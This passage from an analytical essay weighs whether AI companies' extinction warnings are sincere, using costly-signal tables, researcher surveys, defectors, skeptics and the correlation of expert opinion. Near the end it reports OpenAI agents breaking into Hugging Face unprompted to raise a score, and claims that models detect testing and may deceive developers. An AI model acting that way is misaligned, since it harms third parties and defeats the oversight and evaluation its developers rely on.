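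By this standard, the 14-day wait is the most specific evidence of fear that Anthropic has offered, but it also required nearly the smallest sacrifice. The refusal that cost the most in the short run was about something else. The six-week delay falls between the two as evidence of fear, because better alignment would matter most to a company that believed its own warnings, while any company with a trade secret worth a trillion dollars would also want to protect the weights. If Anthropic extends the delay in January while a competitor releases a better model, that would be considerably stronger evidence than anything in the table.

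| Act | Cost | Would it have happened anyway? | Can outsiders check it? | Can the company reverse it? | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses two military uses, February 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly far more in lost customers | Probably not | Yes, two courts examined it | Yes, but it hasn't | Surveillance and unreliable weapons |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About nine weeks of general sales | Possibly, if computing power was short | The restriction, but not the motive | It launched a similar model in June | Cyberattacks |
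| Anthropic admits evaluators, autumn 2026 | Little money, some secrecy | Probably not | Yes, but not how freely they work | Yes | Several, including loss of control |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion | Partly | Only through the evaluators | It can't recover all the lost time | Theft of the model and loss of control |
| Anthropic waits 14 days, from November 2026 | Very little | Probably not | Only through the evaluators | Yes | Recursive self-improvement |
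| Anthropic's founders pledge 80 per cent of their wealth | About $129 billion if they keep the pledge | Probably | Yes, once they give the money | Until they give the money | None in particular |
| OpenAI pledges computing power to safety, 2023 | Large if it had kept the pledge | Probably not | No | It dissolved the team in 2024 | Loss of control |
| OpenAI pauses training, July 2026 | Unknown | Probably, after the break-in | Hardly | Yes | Agents attacking other systems |
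| Google rules out AI for weapons, 2018 | Some defense contracts | Possibly, given the staff protests | Partly | It dropped the promise in 2025 | Weapons and surveillance |
| Musk funds safety research, 2015 | $10 million | Probably not | Yes | No | Several, including extinction |

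## Whether people with nothing to sell share the fear

A company that gives up money for safety shows at most that its leaders are afraid, and they may be afraid of something that will never happen. Even if they turned out to be greedy, the danger could still be real. Rejecting a claim just because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy.

A speaker's motive still matters when the listener has little other evidence. Suppose a mechanic says that your brakes are about to fail and offers to replace them for $600. The mechanic's profit is a reason for doubt unless you can see for yourself that the pads have worn down to the metal. If you can't judge the pads, it makes sense to ask another mechanic who won't get the job. Most people can't inspect a frontier AI model either, but they can find out what researchers outside the companies think.

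### What AI researchers say when someone asks

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The results of her 2024 survey came out in 2026. According to Alexander, 1,580 researchers took part, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI leading to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Seventy-two per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

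The 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent on two versions of the question and 10 per cent on a third. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for the most general version as 16.2 per cent, which is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers.

Most of the people Grace invited didn't reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, she puts the response rate for 2023 at 15 per cent. The rate for 2024 was probably below 10 per cent, since she wrote to tens of thousands of people. If worried researchers were keener to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. But the 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents could earn $50 for taking part. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent,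 the same as everyone else. People with so little interest in the subject seem unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "disempowerment" could mean a world in which people live comfortably but machines make all the decisions. Grace acknowledges that many respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the 2023 survey and pointed to its links with effective altruism.

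In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only about 3 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 11 per cent mentioned malicious use, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Of all the researchers surveyed, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

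The two teams disagree even about the London survey's response rate, because they count different people. O'Donovan's team puts it at 7.6 per cent, counting the 7,595 who started the survey out of 99,516 researchers invited. Grace puts it at 4 per cent, which is close to the 4.3 per cent (4,260) whose responses O'Donovan's team analysed.

Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance could still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already here, but that would be a little odd given how much worse extinction is. Many of the percentages in Grace's survey are probably answers that researchers came up with when asked, rather than fears they think about much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) similarly describes some AI researchers who say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

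Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that industry and university researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk. In Grace's 2023 survey, both groups gave medians of at least 5 per cent. If companies had invented the fear to sell AI, their own researchers should express it more often than university researchers do.

Both surveys took place two years before the Hugging Face break-in. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But a researcher could favor that policy because of worries about jobs or fraud, so the result doesn't show how many share the companies' fear.

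*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, though a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. By comparison, Anthropic's market value fell by more than that between the peak and the close of its first day of trading.

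### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had sold a start-up to Google for $44 million ten years earlier, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as 10 to 20 per cent, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists it as 50 per cent. Hinton has said that his own estimate is the higher one, and that he lowers it because other experts disagree.

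Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo now sees about an 80 per cent chance of AI killing everyone.

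Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares had vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of recklessness. He complained that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners later, but said he had never seen it compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. Someone who only wanted to hurt the company would probably have left that out, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

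These people gave up money or risked it, so they almost certainly mean what they say, but it is harder to infer that they are right. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to resign over it, so the people who leave AI companies in protest are nearly all worried, whatever the true level of danger. We would learn more if we knew what share of all researchers with inside knowledge are as worried as Coxon, but nobody has published that figure.

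They have some interests too. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that relies on donors who take AI risk seriously, and a writer who predicts the end of the world may earn money from a book about it. These interests are much smaller than a founder's stake in Anthropic.

### The people who aren't worried

LeCun shared Hinton's prize but rejects his conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate of the risk as less than 0.01 per cent. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, animals evolved that drive because they had to compete to survive, but engineers decide what an AI system aims for. LeCun also thinks that language models don't properly understand the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence. He expects engineers to make better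 systems safe by improving them gradually, as they did with jet engines.

Researchers who disagree with him reply that a machine could seek power without any instinct for it, because power helps with almost any goal. His argument about the limits of language models has also weakened. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

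Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. He objected to the idea that AI is so frightening that only a few companies should build it, and argued that open development is safer because other people can check the work. He has also said that much of the growing computing power used for AI goes into checking its answers, so it becomes more reliable as it becomes more powerful. This is a fair reply to worries about mistakes, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that pursues the wrong goal, since greater reliability would help it achieve that goal.

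Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests has reason to discount Huang's reassurance too, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments limited training. Suppose Huang would reassure the public with probability 0.95 if he saw no danger and 0.6 if he privately feared it. His reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the probability that he is really unworried from 50 per cent to 61 per cent.

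LeCun's $3 billion company is betting on an alternative to language models, so he gains when investors think language models have reached their limits. But he held his views before he had the company, which counts in his favor, as Amodei's early statements do for Amodei. In 2019, though, LeCun worked for Facebook, which also had an interest in reassuring people about AI.

Some people who have no AI company are skeptical of these warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to change the world over decades, because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. They think this will leave people time to keep it under control. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most of the researchers they surveyed seemed to see AI in a similar way. Disinterested experts therefore disagree about whether Amodei's fear is justified.

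### How much agreement is worth

Many experts agree with Amodei, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they got their views from one another. Suppose an expert will be worried with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. A listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, then hears from ten worried experts.

| How the ten experts formed their views | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the danger is real, starting from 10% |
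|---|---|---|
| Each worked independently | 1,024 | 99% |
| Five pairs, with each pair sharing one source | 32 | 78% |
| Two groups of five, with each group sharing one source | 4 | 31% |
| All ten relied on the same source | 2 | 18% |

The listener also has to count the experts who aren't worried. In this example, an expert has a 0.2 probability of not being worried if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, so each independent expert who isn't worried would divide the odds that the danger is real by three.

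Many of the people who warn about AI have worked together, so their warnings are not fully independent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neither man's view is a fully independent check on Amodei's. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano made up the whole of OpenAI's safety team, and in 2018 they wrote a paper with Irving on how to supervise AI.

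Many people who work on AI safety also depend on the same few funders, read the same websites and make friends at the same conferences. Somebody who doubts the danger is unlikely to make a career of preventing it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50 per cent, ten times the median in Grace's 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, though the question was slightly different and AI had improved since the survey.

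Even the big surveys contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the answers from the 1,580 researchers in Grace's survey have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, they provide about as much information as 10 independent answers. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as 2.

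In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question from Grace's survey. Their answers are not 241 additional independent opinions, because developers train these models on much of the same text, which probably includes reports of Grace's results.

Skeptics influence one another too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes how academics became wary of bold predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. A young researcher who learns that serious people don't speculate about superintelligence may call the danger remote without looking into it.

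### Building AI and predicting its effects

People who are good at building AI can be bad at predicting what it will do to the world. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton later admitted he had spoken too broadly. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain runaway self-improvement was months away.

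The surveys also suggest that researchers' probabilities are rough guesses. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet in 2023 the researchers Grace asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 per cent, while those she asked about AI in general gave 5 per cent. In another study, Ezra Karger and colleagues first gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower.

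People with excellent records of predicting world events, known as "superforecasters", have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament that Karger helped run, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. But the superforecasters did worse at predicting progress in AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, so their estimates of the danger may also have been too low.

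Grace thinks her respondents' forecasts are useful because they show that some people who work on AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and the survey can show this worry exists even if all of them are badly wrong.

### Evidence that needs nobody's word

Outsiders can take the July break-in at Hugging Face seriously without trusting a company's warnings. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack though nobody had told them to, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that an international scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident.

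The incident also counts against LeCun's argument about the drive to dominate, since the agents were only trying to get a better score. LeCun could fairly reply that OpenAI built a bad test and that engineers will learn from it. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts think such incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

Extinction would require much more than a break-in. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that an AI system would have to become far more capable, somebody would have to deploy it, and it would have to defeat every safeguard. Each of these steps needs its own argument. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can ignore limits people set for them, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat a government trying to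 stop them.

### What only the companies know

Outsiders can read the arguments about superintelligence as easily as Amodei can, but they can't see the models that companies haven't released. A company may use a new model for months before the public can try it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition with 1,171 signatories, says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". An academic who has used only public models can't easily check this.

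Economists who study AI progress have to rely on the companies for much of their evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites three internal figures:

- Anthropic's researchers thought that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- When Anthropic compared the model's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers in April, the model's were better 64 per cent of the time. The figure for models released in 2025 was 50 per cent.
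- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

According to the paper, the first figure is likely overstated, and the companies have a commercial reason to publish all three. The figures are still more useful than another estimate of the chance of extinction, because an inspector with access to the companies could check them. They also show that outside experts aren't always independent of the companies. An economist who concludes from these figures that AI research is speeding up is partly repeating what Anthropic and OpenAI have said.

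Employees also know about incidents that leave no trace outside the company. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, but if a model deceives its developers during training, the public will hear about it only if the company or an employee reports it. Coxon, a researcher who left the company in protest, told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The company's prospectus contains a similar warning.

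Insiders can also report what executives say in private. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he has heard the same people express fear in private. His account contradicts the theory that executives exaggerate their fear in public. But nobody else can check it, and it is evidence only of what the executives believe.

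Insiders have less of an advantage in judging the risk of extinction, because nobody at Anthropic has seen a superintelligence. Hubinger knows more than an academic about how today's models behave and how well current safety methods work, and that knowledge is relevant to his forecast. But to arrive at a 10 per cent chance of extinction, he also has to rely on much the same arguments as Hinton, who left the industry in 2023. LeCun has heard those arguments and doesn't accept them.
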